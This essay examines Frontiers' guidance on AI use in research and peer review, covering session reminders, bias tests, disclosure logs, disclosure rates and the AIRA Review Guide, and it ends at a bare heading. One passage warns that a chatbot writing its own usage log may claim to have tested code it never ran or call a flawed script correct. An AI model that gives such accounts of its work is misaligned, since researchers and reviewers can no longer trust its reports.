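All of this is harder in a long session because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure it in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. In *Stay traceable*, Frontiers gives a typical range of 8,000 to 200,000 tokens and warns that a model progressively "forgets" earlier instructions. For sessions longer than 15 to 20 exchanges, it recommends pasting in a reminder every 15 messages.

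The upper figure was out of date when Frontiers published it in April 2026. Google offered models with context windows of a million tokens in 2024, and OpenAI followed in April 2025. The lower figure may still apply to a small model on a hospital's server, and chat subscriptions can have lower limits than the versions sold to developers. Researchers therefore need to check the limit for their own tool and account.

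Counting messages is a crude way to decide when to send a reminder. An 8,000-token context window holds about 6,000 words, so one pasted article could fill it in the first message. Fifteen 300-word exchanges total 4,500 words, a tiny part of a 200,000-token window.

Models can also go wrong long before the context window is full. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) used more than 200,000 simulated conversations to test 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, mostly because the models became less reliable. They often settled on an answer too early and then failed to recover. Repeating the earlier instructions helped but did not close the gap.

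Laban and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be smaller now. They also studied incomplete instructions, which is a slightly different problem from forgetting a rule. Still, their findings support the last part of Frontiers' advice, to start a new session and paste in the full instructions if the model can't restate them accurately. It would often be better to do this as soon as problems appear.

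The reminder prompt is also flawed because it repeats only three general rules: do not invent anything, flag uncertainty, and admit when a claim can't be verified. It covers the other constraints from the start of the session only with a statement that they still apply and a request that the model summarize them. If the original message has dropped out of the context window, the model has nothing to summarize and may produce a plausible list instead. The researcher needs a saved copy of the constraints to check that list, and if she has one, she could paste it in instead of asking for a summary. A model can also repeat a rule correctly and break it in the next paragraph, so she learns more by checking its latest output against the rule.

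### Testing for bias

An AI output can be accurate for the people a researcher had in mind and still fail for others. *Embed equity* includes a prompt that researchers can use to request a list of groups the output may serve poorly, three ways to adapt it to underrepresented settings, and a short note on limitations that they can include in the paper.

In the clinic study, she might use the prompt on an AI-drafted recommendation that all clinics send reminders by text. A good answer would point out that the recommendation assumes every patient has a private phone and reads the message's language. If a household shares one phone, a reminder from a psychiatric clinic could reveal a diagnosis. She could adapt the recommendation by offering voice calls, translating the messages or leaving out the clinic's name.

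The tool's biases, which Frontiers warns about, could hide such problems. A model trained mostly on English-language research may lack information about how families in a particular region use their phones, and it won't list a problem that its training text rarely mentioned. Frontiers therefore tells researchers to check outputs against trusted non-AI sources, consult local experts and test outputs with reviewers from different places and backgrounds. She could show the draft reminder to a few patients who speak different languages and ask what they would do next.

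She can run some tests herself. If she uses the model on the hospital's server to sort patients' comments by theme, she could have a fluent speaker translate 20 English complaints into another language that patients use, then compare how the model sorts the two sets. If it labels a complaint "rude staff" in English and "other" in translation, her summary will undercount the problems of patients who wrote in that language. Twenty comments are too few to estimate the size of the difference but may be enough to reveal a large one.

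When a test reveals a problem, Frontiers suggests using more varied examples, changing the method or stating the limitation, and recording what changed. The ready-made limitations note is the riskiest part of the prompt, because the tool writes it before anyone has run a test. A warning that results "may not generalize to low-resource settings" fits almost any study, but it looks like evidence that someone investigated. The researcher should write the note after the tests and include the test results.

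### Images and the 2024 rat figure

How to check an image depends on whether it is evidence or an illustration. A microscope photograph is evidence, and a generative tool that sharpens it may add detail that wasn't in the sample. The researcher has to keep the original file and compare every processed version with it, and she should not use generative AI to fill in missing parts. A diagram of a cell is an illustration with no original, so she has to check each structure and label against a reliable reference, such as an anatomy textbook, and ask a specialist if she isn't one.

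This check was skipped for a review article that Frontiers published on 13 February 2024 in its journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*. The article was about sperm stem cells and a signalling pathway called JAK/STAT. One figure showed a rat with impossibly large genitals and labels such as "testtomcels" and "dissilced". The diagrams of cells and signalling were also nonsense. The authors had disclosed in the article that they made the images with Midjourney, an AI image generator.

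Readers mocked the figures on social media, and within days Frontiers began investigating. It reported that one reviewer had raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for revisions, that the authors had not responded, and that it had failed to act on this because of a fault in its own processes. A reviewer told the news site Motherboard that he had assessed only the scientific content. Because the authors had credited Midjourney, he considered it the publisher's job to decide about the images. Frontiers retracted the article on 16 February, three days after publication, saying it did not meet the journal's standards of editorial and scientific rigour.

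The authors had disclosed their use of the tool, and a reviewer had noticed the problem, but the figures were still published. Anyone who read the labels could have seen that they were not words. The disclosure may even have made matters worse, since one reviewer took it as a reason to leave the images to somebody else. The example disclosure in *Be transparent* states who checked the outputs, so following it would have required the authors to name a person.

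AIRA was already screening manuscripts by then. In *Artificial intelligence*, Frontiers now lists image manipulation among its checks, but such screening usually looks for altered or duplicated pictures. A newly generated drawing can be neither and still be anatomically wrong, so authors can't count on the publisher's software to catch it.

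## Recording AI use and disclosing it

A researcher who tests an AI output also needs a record of the test. A reviewer may ask months later how she checked her code, and by then she may not remember which version she ran. In *Stay traceable*, Frontiers recommends keeping an AI-use log under version control, which saves earlier versions of the file and shows what changed and when. Researchers should also be ready to share these records if someone questions the work.

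### The opening and closing prompts

Frontiers' prompt for the start of a session has blanks for the project and its stage. It limits the tool to named tasks, rules out citations the user hasn't verified, and asks for a log entry at the end.

A tool can break these limits, but they are still useful in the record because they show what she wanted from it before she started. If she asked only for code and the conversation contains two paragraphs on why reminders work, a colleague can ask whether those paragraphs influenced her discussion section. She may need to adapt the prompt's ban on generating results, because in the study of 312 clinic patients she wants the assistant to run code on invented rows, which produces numbers. She could allow that and forbid any estimate about the real patients.

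Frontiers offers a short prompt and a long one for the end of the session. The short one is a request for a dated log entry, a one- or two-sentence draft disclosure based strictly on that entry, and a verification checklist. The long one is a request for an audit record with eight items.

A separate prompt produces a reproducibility note, which lists the final prompts word for word, the key settings if available, and the assumptions the tool made. The assumptions are probably the most useful part, because a reader who disagrees with one can change it and rerun the analysis. In the clinic study, they would include leaving out cancelled appointments and keeping patients whose age is blank.

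### Why the same prompt gives different results

Frontiers applies traceability to the process, so a chatbot's output doesn't have to be exactly reproducible. It often isn't, because the model usually picks each token, or fragment of text, partly at random. A 300-word abstract is about 400 tokens long. If the model has a 99% chance of picking its first choice each time, the chance that it does so for the whole abstract is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%.

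Some tools let users turn this randomness down or off, but the output can still vary. The provider may have updated the model or its hidden instructions, or a web search may return different pages. Tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers can also change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

How much this matters depends on what the researcher does with the output. The assistant may never write the same script twice, but the saved script should give the same answer whenever someone runs it on the same data with the same software. She therefore needs to keep the script, and it doesn't matter much whether the assistant could write it again.

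Sorting patients' comments by theme is different because the model's output is part of the findings. If a second run moves 30 of 300 comments to another theme, readers need to know. Using the hospital's own server helps because the model on it stays the same until someone replaces it. The researcher can record the version and settings, run the sorting twice and report how often the two runs agree.

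### A log entry for the clinic study

Suppose the hospital's enterprise assistant is ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researcher has just used it to write her analysis code. Her entry could follow the eight items of the audit, with one addition:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Date, tool and version | 14 September 2026, 10:05 to 11:10. ChatGPT (OpenAI), hospital enterprise account. The settings page lists the model as GPT-5.6 Sol |
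| 2. Tasks and outputs | I asked for Python code to compare missed appointments with and without reminders. The tool wrote three versions of one script |
| 3. Data provided | Column names, data types and six invented patients. No patient records |
| 4. Claims to verify | The script leaves out cancelled appointments, keeps patients whose age is blank and groups appointments by patient |
| 5. Sources | None |
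| 6. Uncertainties | The real spreadsheet may contain codes that the invented rows lack |
| 7. How to verify | Run the script on the invented patients, where the missed rate with reminders should be 20%. Check 20 real records by hand on a hospital computer |
| 8. Suggested disclosure | I saved the tool's draft and rewrote it |
| Added: what we checked | Version 1 gave 33% because it counted a cancellation as a missed appointment. Version 3 gave 20%. On 15 September our statistician read version 3, ran both checks and found no errors |

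The last row is the most important, and none of Frontiers' prompts produces it. The audit covers how the user should verify the riskiest parts, but the tool can't report what she did afterwards on another computer. Without that row, the entry contains only a plan for checking. Frontiers' definition of traceability includes what was verified, so she has to add the row herself.

A small use needs much less. "14 September, ChatGPT, asked for ten titles, used none" is a perfectly good entry.

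### The problem with a log written by the tool

A model predicts the text of a log as it predicts any other text, so it may tidy up a prompt it was supposed to copy word for word, or state that it tested code it never ran. In a long session, it may also omit or guess at messages that have dropped out of its context window.

The log can also repeat the error it is supposed to expose. Suppose the spreadsheet uses "C" for "cancelled" but the assistant took it to mean "completed". Its script would count cancellations as attended appointments, and the assistant might still write in its log that the script handles cancellations correctly. A reader with only the log would have no reason to doubt this.

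The remedy is to save the raw transcript, ideally by exporting the whole conversation to a file after the tool has written its log. The log then serves as an index to the transcript, and a colleague can check any entry against what the user and the tool wrote. Leaving the conversation in the chat history is riskier because the provider or the hospital may delete old chats. *Natural Products in Hashimoto's Thyroiditis*, a review article whose authors used ChatGPT in September 2026, includes an AI statement offering the journal the prompt history from the project's chat archive on request. That is a good offer, but it depends on the archive still existing.

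A transcript usually leaves out the provider's hidden instructions, and it contains every confidential detail the user typed. In its *Guidelines for authors*, Frontiers encourages authors to upload all prompts and outputs as supplementary files. The researcher could do this with the coding session, which contains no patient data. Uploading the transcript of the comment sorting would publish patients' own words, so that transcript has to stay on the hospital's server.

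### Writing the disclosure

The template in *Be transparent* has a slot for the tool and its version, the task, the stage of research, the types of input, what the tool was not used for, and who checked the output. For the clinic study, the result might be:

> We used ChatGPT (OpenAI, model GPT-5.6 Sol) to write Python code during the analysis and to edit the abstract during drafting. We gave the tool column names, six invented patient records and a draft abstract. We did not give it patient data or use it to interpret the results. Our statistician tested the code on data with known answers, and the first author compared the edited abstract with the original.

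Frontiers requires authors to give the name, version, model and source of the AI technology they use. The template has no field for the source, so an author who only fills in the blanks could leave out the provider and break the rule.

The statement must appear in the acknowledgements and, "if applicable", in the methods section. Frontiers doesn't explain when the methods section is applicable. A sensible reading is that the code should be mentioned in both places because it affects the results, while the edited abstract needs to be mentioned only in the acknowledgements.

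The cancer genetics paper *Domain-Level Distribution of Pathogenic BRCA1/2 Somatic Mutations* has a fairly detailed AI disclosure in its methods section. The authors report using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, accessed on 15 May 2026, to help write code for extracting data and running statistical tests. They say they reviewed and verified all code outputs but don't explain how. The final sentence of the clinic disclosure is more useful because readers can judge from it whether the check was adequate.

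Editors often receive less information than this. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* reports on interviews with editors of health professions education journals. Most expected authors to name the tool, specify the task and accept responsibility for the material, but they said these basics were often missing or in the wrong place.

The audit's eighth item, which asks the tool to suggest disclosure wording, could make statements more generic. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found an identical statement in 95 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition, and a text detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. The statement covered the right topics. It promised full responsibility and denied any use of AI in research design or data analysis. That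 denial may have been true of some of the 95 papers, but a reader has little reason to trust it for any particular one.

### Should authors disclose minor uses?

Frontiers advises disclosing even minor uses of AI, which it hopes will encourage openness and trust. Authors then don't have to decide which uses are important enough to report, and if everyone mentions small uses, doing so stops looking like an admission of wrongdoing. But readers of a long list can miss the one use that affected the results, and a complete list would be hard to compile now that word processors and search engines have AI built in.

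A proposed international standard sets a higher threshold for disclosure. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), published as a draft for consultation in July 2026, proposes that authors disclose AI use if it "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", or has another substantive influence on the research or how they report it. Research integrity specialists had discussed the standard at the World Conference on Research Integrity in Vancouver that May, with support from COPE and the International Science Council, among others.

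AI use meets the threshold if a reviewer or reader in the author's field would reasonably need to know about it to understand how she did the research or to assess its reliability. If AI made or influenced a decision that an expert would normally make, the author has to disclose it even if a person later verified the result. Repeated minor uses can also add up to a substantive one. Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting are generally exempt, but Frontiers advises authors to disclose when in doubt.

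*Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) says disclosure should be proportionate and make researchers think about how they use AI, without becoming a box-ticking exercise or a stigma. Weaver and colleagues planned to refine the draft into a "Vancouver Standard" between late 2026 and early 2027, so the threshold is still a proposal.

The two approaches, and Frontiers' binding policy, give different answers for the clinic study:

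| Use of AI | Playbook | Draft standard | Frontiers' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting ten titles, all rejected | Disclose | No need | No need |
| Polishing the abstract | Disclose | No need, unless the meaning changes | Must disclose |
| Writing the analysis code | Disclose | Disclose | Probably must disclose |
| Sorting patients' comments by theme | Disclose | Disclose | Unclear |

The phrase "written or visual content" in *Editorial policies and publication ethics* clearly includes an abstract polished with AI, which the draft standard would usually exempt. Code is arguably written content, but a list assigning comments to themes fits the phrase poorly. Frontiers' rule is therefore clearest about polishing an abstract, which matters least to the findings of these three uses.

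Another weakness of the draft standard is that authors may not notice when polishing has changed the meaning. If the researcher misses a changed verb that overstates her finding, she will conclude she has nothing to disclose. Matsubara (2026) raises a related problem in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*. Many existing journal rules require disclosure for editing but not for checking grammar, and the line between the two is unclear.

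The researcher can avoid most of this dispute by logging everything, since an extra line takes her almost no effort. The disclosure can then focus on the code, the comments and, because Frontiers requires it, the abstract. This would go against the playbook's advice about rejected titles, but readers probably wouldn't miss them.

Researchers seem to lean towards the draft standard's view. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while writing or editing code averaged 2.96 and editing a paper for readability below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work with loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when a person supervised it closely. The respondents were volunteers from one field, and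 they disagreed widely.

Actual disclosures are very different. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This must be partly because far more people use AI for editing than for making data. Authors may also be more willing to disclose uses that nobody objects to.

### Standard vocabularies

A disclosure such as "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity" could describe anything from fixing commas to rewriting the argument. *GAIDeT*, a Leiden Madtrics blog post by the developers of the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, gives a nearly identical sentence as an example of vague disclosure. With the taxonomy, authors identify the stage of research and the task they delegated, and an online generator turns their answers into a standard statement. The developers acknowledge that the taxonomy cannot guarantee verification, since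 it only records what authors choose to report.

The draft standard proposes 18 task categories. In the clinic study, the code would come under "computer code generation/refinement/auditing", the comments under "qualitative data analysis" and the abstract under "editing or rewriting". Shared labels would let a reader or a program find every paper in which AI analysed qualitative data, which is almost impossible with free text. The labels don't show how well anyone checked the work, but the draft also includes sample statements in which a named author says how they checked it, for example by rerunning all the analyses with established scripts.

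The draft leaves open where authors should disclose AI use. If they do so in the methods section, readers see each use in context but have to look for it. A separate statement is easier to find and compare, but singles AI out from other software. The draft also asks whether journals should require a statement from everyone, including those with nothing to disclose. At present, a missing statement can mean that an author used no AI, considered the use too minor to report, hid it or never thought about disclosing it.

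### How many authors disclose

Low disclosure rates are the main evidence that current rules aren't working. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about 0.1%. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that in that quarter, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI text for each one that disclosed it.

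Both figures probably exaggerate the problem. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals want them in a separate section before the references, where this search could miss them. The 40 to 1 ratio also divides an estimate of how much text is AI-generated by the share of papers with a disclosure, so it is better evidence of a large gap than of the gap's exact size.

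Journals that ask every author directly about AI use get higher disclosure rates, though still low ones. BMJ Group made the question mandatory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals between then and November and found that 5.7% disclosed AI use. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found a rate of 2.7% among 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

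AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their result with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers reported using AI. Authors very likely underreport their AI use, but the comparison isn't exact, because a researcher who sometimes uses AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript.

Disclosure rates vary widely between fields and seem to depend on how venues ask for disclosure. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers 1.8 million engineering articles. Disclosures appeared in 1.1% of those from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025, and were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. ICLR 2026 also encouraged a separate section, and 64% of its submissions had a statement. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, found disclosures in about one in five economics working papers from July to October 2026.

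| Study | Sample | Share that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 medical submissions, 2023 to 2025 | 2.7% |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* | Engineering articles from 2025 | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 medical submissions, 2024 | 5.7% |
| Fourie | Economics working papers, July to October 2026 | About 20% |
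| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

The more recent figures tend to be higher, but they come from fields where people are more familiar with AI, so they don't show that medical authors have become equally open about using it.

### What detectors miss

Studies that compare detected with declared use rely on software that recognizes a style of writing, so they can reveal little about other uses. Only about one in eight papers that Fourie's detector flagged disclosed AI use, which looks like widespread concealment. But the detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that did disclose AI use. Roughly four in five of the disclosures he could classify involved work such as data analysis or coding, like the clinic researcher's, which leaves no trace in the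 prose of an introduction.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) provides figures for roughly correcting such detector errors. By March 2025, a detector flagged 11.2% of papers in JAMA Network Open, few of which disclosed AI use. It flagged 40% of the papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model. It also flagged up to 2.2% of papers in any month before chatbots became popular, presumably in error. If the detector catches 40% of AI-assisted papers and wrongly flags 2.2% of the others, the true share *x* satisfies 0.40*x* + 0.022(1 − *x*) = 0.112, so *x* is about 24%, more than twice the flagged share.

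This assumes that authors who disclose their AI use rely on AI about as heavily as those who don't, but nobody knows whether this is true. He and Bu also note that their method can't distinguish polishing from writing whole passages. Some of the undisclosed use they detected would therefore need no disclosure under the draft standard, even if the journal's current rules require it.

### Does disclosure reduce trust?

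Authors have reasons not to disclose AI use. Weaver and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which around a third of researchers had never disclosed their use of AI when publishing, and note that studies have found disclosure can reduce trust in scholarly work. Matsubara writes that authors may fear either a lower score for a polished manuscript with an AI disclosure or criticism for awkward English if they didn't use AI.

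The experimental evidence on these fears is mixed. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, in which people rated research abstracts labelled with different levels of human and AI involvement. Abstracts that a person had written and AI had edited were rated highest for clarity, while those labelled as entirely AI-written were rated lowest for quality and trust. Without a label, readers speculated about where the text came from. Disclosure ended those suspicions and increased trust.

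If that result holds for whole papers, the clinic researcher risks little by disclosing that AI edited her abstract, as long as she makes clear that she wrote it. But rating an abstract is very different from deciding whether to recommend rejection. A better test would compare reviewers' recommendations on the same manuscript with and without a disclosure.

Disclosure may also harm some authors more than others. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that authors who disclose AI translation may reveal that they aren't native English speakers, which could trigger reviewers' biases. They suggest hiding disclosures about language support during review. This would help less at Frontiers, where reviewers already know the authors' names and institutions.

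Disclosing AI use can also protect an author. If a detector wrongly flags her paper as mostly AI-written, a statement she made at submission is evidence of how she used AI. A dated transcript is stronger evidence because an editor can compare it with the manuscript.

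## Reviewing a manuscript with AI

A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot puts someone else's work at risk rather than their own. Frontiers sets stricter limits for reviewers than for authors and gives reviewers its own tool, AIRA Review Guide. *Getting to know AIRA*, from September 2025, already listed answering reviewers' quick questions among AIRA's tasks.

### What reviewers may do

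AIRA Review Guide is a chat window in the "Reviewer" tab of the review forum. Reviewers can type their own prompts or use ready-made ones, which Frontiers describes as questions that probe a study's integrity and accuracy. Frontiers suggests using the tool to summarize the manuscript, extract its claims or find gaps. *Artificial intelligence* describes the tool as optional.

Under the reviewer version of *AIRA Review Guide*, those who use the tool have to:

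- read the entire manuscript themselves, including the figures and tables
- use the answers only to support their own analysis, and base any recommendation on their own expertise
- check every answer, including any references, and support their points with links or in-text references
- write the review themselves, without copying and pasting text from AIRA into it or into messages to the authors
- declare in the review questionnaire that they used the tool
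- keep manuscripts, research content and reviewer reports out of external AI tools, meaning any outside Frontiers' own platform.

Reviewers also have to tell Frontiers if they learn that someone else is misusing AI. Handling editors watch for signs of misuse, and their queries can delay the review.

Frontiers calls the ready-made prompts a starting point and a guide to the questions reviewers should be asking. That fits poorly with using the tool only to support one's own analysis, because a reviewer who opens it first may examine only what the prompts cover. As with AI summaries, it is safer to read the paper and make notes first, so that the reviewer knows which points came from the tool and need more checking.

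The ban on pasting makes reviewers read what they borrow, though they can still paraphrase a mistake. It is hardest on people who review in a second language. They can't paste in AIRA's polished version of a comment, and they can't have another chatbot correct their grammar, because the ban on external tools covers reviewer reports. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a sizeable proportion of researchers supported using AI for this kind of language editing, although many authors were uncomfortable with AI-generated reviews.

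Reviewers need to finish their checks before the interactive stage, because the *Reviewer guidelines* allow them to edit a report only during independent review. After that, a false claim from the assistant would stay in the report, and the reviewer could correct it only in the discussion.

### Where Frontiers' pages disagree

The January 2026 page is no longer Frontiers' newest text on the subject. The reviewer guidelines from May 2026 are looser, and the formal policy in *Editorial policies and publication ethics*, as it stood in November 2025, adds a condition that neither of the other pages mentions:

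| What the reviewer wants to do | Formal policy (November 2025) | *AIRA Review Guide* (January 2026) | *Reviewer guidelines* (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste the methods section into a public chatbot | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ask a public chatbot a general question about statistics | Only with prior approval, and disclosed to the authors | Unclear | May be permitted |
| Ask AIRA to help draft a comment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
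| Paste AIRA's draft into the review | Not covered | Forbidden | Not covered |

All three pages forbid sharing manuscript content with external tools. The May guidelines also tell reviewers to follow Frontiers' AI policy, so the guidelines probably don't replace the stricter rules. To be safe, a reviewer should ask the editorial team before using any external tool and write every sentence of her report herself.

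The approval rule seems excessive for general questions. Asking a chatbot what a confidence interval means reveals no more about the manuscript than looking it up in a textbook. But a reviewer who asks which statistical model suits repeated appointments can easily add that the study is about text-message reminders in 312 clinic patients, which would reveal the design of unpublished research.

Frontiers' advice to early-career reviewers adds to the confusion. *AI in peer review* (2025), on its Field notes blog, recommends giving AI bullet points to turn into a "cohesive, polite, and structured review". The article covers reviewing for any journal and warns against putting confidential manuscripts into public tools. But a Frontiers reviewer who followed this tip with an outside chatbot would break the publisher's rule on reviewer reports, and one who used AIRA would have to rewrite the result.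 A better tip in the article is to practise on one's own old manuscript, which puts nobody else's work at risk.

### Why the system is closed, and what Frontiers discloses about it

Frontiers says the closed system protects authors' intellectual property and privacy. An unpublished manuscript may contain an idea that a competitor could use, an unpatented invention or details about patients. The authors agreed to show it to Frontiers and its reviewers, but not to the company behind a reviewer's AI tool. ICMJE, the medical editors' committee whose authorship criteria Frontiers follows, also links reviewers' use of AI to confidentiality in *Use of AI by Reviewers*.

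Frontiers' most specific promise, on the *AIRA Review Guide* page for handling editors, is that the tool doesn't share unpublished material or metadata with external AI tools, training models or databases. Frontiers also says it developed the tool fully in-house. This could mean that it trained its own language model, or that it built the tool around another developer's model and runs it on computers it controls. Either could keep the manuscript private, but a reviewer can't tell which she is using.

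The playbook's six questions about AI tools are a fair test of how much Frontiers discloses:

| Question | What Frontiers discloses about AIRA Review Guide |
|---|---|
| What is it trained to do? | It helps reviewers summarize manuscripts, extract claims and find gaps |
| Where does its training data come from? | "Curated, policy-aligned datasets" for AIRA as a whole, with no sources named |
| How does it protect data? | A closed system, but no stated period for keeping conversations |
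| Can users trace and verify its outputs? | No model name, version number or error rates |
| Who is accountable? | Frontiers runs the tool, but the reviewer answers for the review |
| What can users share with it? | The manuscript under review |

With this many gaps, AIRA Review Guide counts as high-risk under the playbook, but reviewers are not allowed to use another tool for the manuscript. Following the playbook strictly would limit them to low-impact tasks. They could ask AIRA where the paper discusses missing data, but not whether the authors handled it correctly.

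Frontiers says that it regularly tests updates to AIRA for precision, recall and consistency, and audits the system for bias and privacy. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the tool reports. If a paper has ten problems and the tool reports twelve, six of them real, its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. Low precision wastes a reviewer's time, but low recall is more dangerous because a short list of problems can make a bad paper look sound.

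Frontiers doesn't publish the results of these tests, and it describes them only for AIRA as a whole, which includes more than 40 automated checks. Such measures are easier to apply to a check that either flags an image or doesn't than to a chat assistant that answers open questions. Without separate figures for AIRA Review Guide, a reviewer can't tell how often its answers about statistics are wrong.

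### One permitted tool

Frontiers allows its own AI tool to be used on manuscripts under review and prohibits all others, although *Frontiers launches unique AI practical guidance for researchers, editors, and reviewers* presents the guidance as a move beyond "allowed / not allowed" rules. The four permission-to-proceed checks apply to reviewers too, but using an external tool on a manuscript always fails the policies check, however secure the tool is and however carefully the reviewer would verify its output.

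There are good reasons for this arrangement. A reviewer is usually an unpaid volunteer with about a week and a half for her first report, and Frontiers can't expect her to study an AI company's contract. If thousands of reviewers each decided which tools were secure, some would get it wrong, and no one could recover the manuscripts they had shared. This would harm authors who had no say in the decision. An in-house tool keeps the manuscript with a company that already has it. It also gives every reviewer the same access, including those whose universities don't pay for an AI service.

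In *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review*, Vicario (2026) argues that publishers that rely on AI themselves should not block conscientious reviewers from using it, because bans lead reviewers to hide their use. Giving reviewers an approved tool is a reasonable response, since people who can get help within the rules have less reason to break them.

But Vicario's argument is also a reason to oppose Frontiers' ban. If AIRA gives poor answers, some reviewers will use a better chatbot, and the ban will lead them to hide it. Vicario proposes keeping manuscripts out of tools that lack appropriate privacy and data-handling standards, which would let reviewers use tools that meet them. Frontiers' rule has no exception for such tools. A reader asked in a comment under the article which current tools have appropriate standards, and a public list of approved tools would tell reviewers.

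The ban is hardest to justify when the model runs on the reviewer's own laptop. The manuscript would never leave her computer, where she may already have a copy, so the privacy argument is very weak. Frontiers could object that it can't confirm where the model runs, but it can't confirm what she does with any other tool either.

A publisher-owned tool also creates a conflict of interest. Frontiers charges fees for most of the papers it publishes, so it would make more money if its assistant made reviewers more lenient. There is no evidence that this happens, but outsiders cannot rule it out without test results. An in-house system can also malfunction. Shuzo Sakata, a neuroscientist at the University of Strathclyde, told Singh Chawla that the automated system invited another reviewer after he had decided to reject a manuscript. A different part of AIRA handles these invitations, but the error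 is a reason to ask for evidence about the chat assistant too.

Peer review is also less scientifically reliable when both reviewers use the same assistant. Frontiers keeps their reports separate at first so that one reviewer can catch what the other misses. If both ask the same model about the statistics, they may accept the same wrong answer, and the handling editor will see two experts who agree.

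On balance, the ban on uploads to public chatbots is right, because a leak can't be undone and the authors haven't agreed to the risk. The rule allowing only Frontiers' tool is harder to justify. The case for it would be much stronger if Frontiers named the model behind the tool, published its error rates and made an exception for models that run entirely on the reviewer's own machine.

### A reviewer questions the 312-patient paper

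Suppose the researcher has submitted her study of text-message reminders to a Frontiers journal. The study has 156 patients in each group and five appointments per patient. Patients who received reminders missed 125 of 780 appointments (16%), and the others missed 164 of 780 (21%). According to the abstract, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 8.8. The interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

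The reviewer reads the paper and notes her concerns. She then asks AIRA Review Guide whether the numbers in the abstract match those in the results. It answers that the results table gives a different interval, from −0.7 to 10.7. It adds that the abstract's interval may have been calculated as if all 1,560 appointments were independent, although the methods section groups them by patient.

This is a useful answer, and she can check the first part in a minute by looking at both places in the manuscript. The explanation takes a short calculation. If the appointments were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

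√(0.16 × 0.84 / 780 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 780) ≈ 0.0196, or about 2 percentage points.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.8 points either side of 5, which reproduces the interval in the abstract. But appointments by the same patient aren't independent, because someone who missed the last one is more likely to miss the next. The paper reports a correlation of 0.3 between a patient's appointments. With five appointments per patient, this multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 and the margin by √2.2, or about 1.48. The margin is then 5.7 points and the interval is −0.7 to 10.7, as in the table.

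The assistant was right that the abstract gives the wrong interval. The correct interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with reminders having no effect, but a reader of the abstract would conclude that reminders work. Perhaps the authors took the interval from an early version of the analysis and forgot to update it. The reviewer describes the problem in her own words, gives the line number and the table, and asks the authors to correct the interval and the conclusion.

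Next, she asks whether the sample is large enough. The assistant replies that a study needs at least 384 participants for 95% confidence, so 312 is too few. This answer is wrong, although it sounds authoritative and 384 is a figure used in statistics.

She can find out by looking up where the number comes from. It is the sample size for a survey that estimates a single percentage to within 5 points:

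1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

The paper compares two groups over repeated appointments, so this formula doesn't apply. If she had copied the claim into her review, the authors could have refuted it in one sentence, and the handling editor might have taken her other comments less seriously.

The study may still be too small, for a different reason. The standard error is about 2.9 points after grouping by patient, so the true difference would have to be about 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study found a difference of 5 points. A reviewer who knew only that 384 was the wrong number might have dropped a legitimate concern about sample size. She needs either to know enough statistics to ask the right question or to tell the handling editor that the paper requires a statistician.

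The first answer was easier to check because all the evidence was in the manuscript. The second depended on a rule from outside it, and checking AIRA's answers to such questions requires a textbook or a specialist. Neither check would reveal what the answers omitted. For example, they might leave out that the patients chose to sign up for the reminders, which could explain the whole difference. The reviewer might learn this from a single sentence in the methods section, which is a good reason to read the paper first.

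Frontiers requires her to declare that she used the tool but doesn't specify how much detail to give. A useful declaration would be "I used AIRA Review Guide to compare the abstract with the results and to ask about sample size. I recalculated the confidence interval and rejected the answer about sample size."

### How many reviews AI writes

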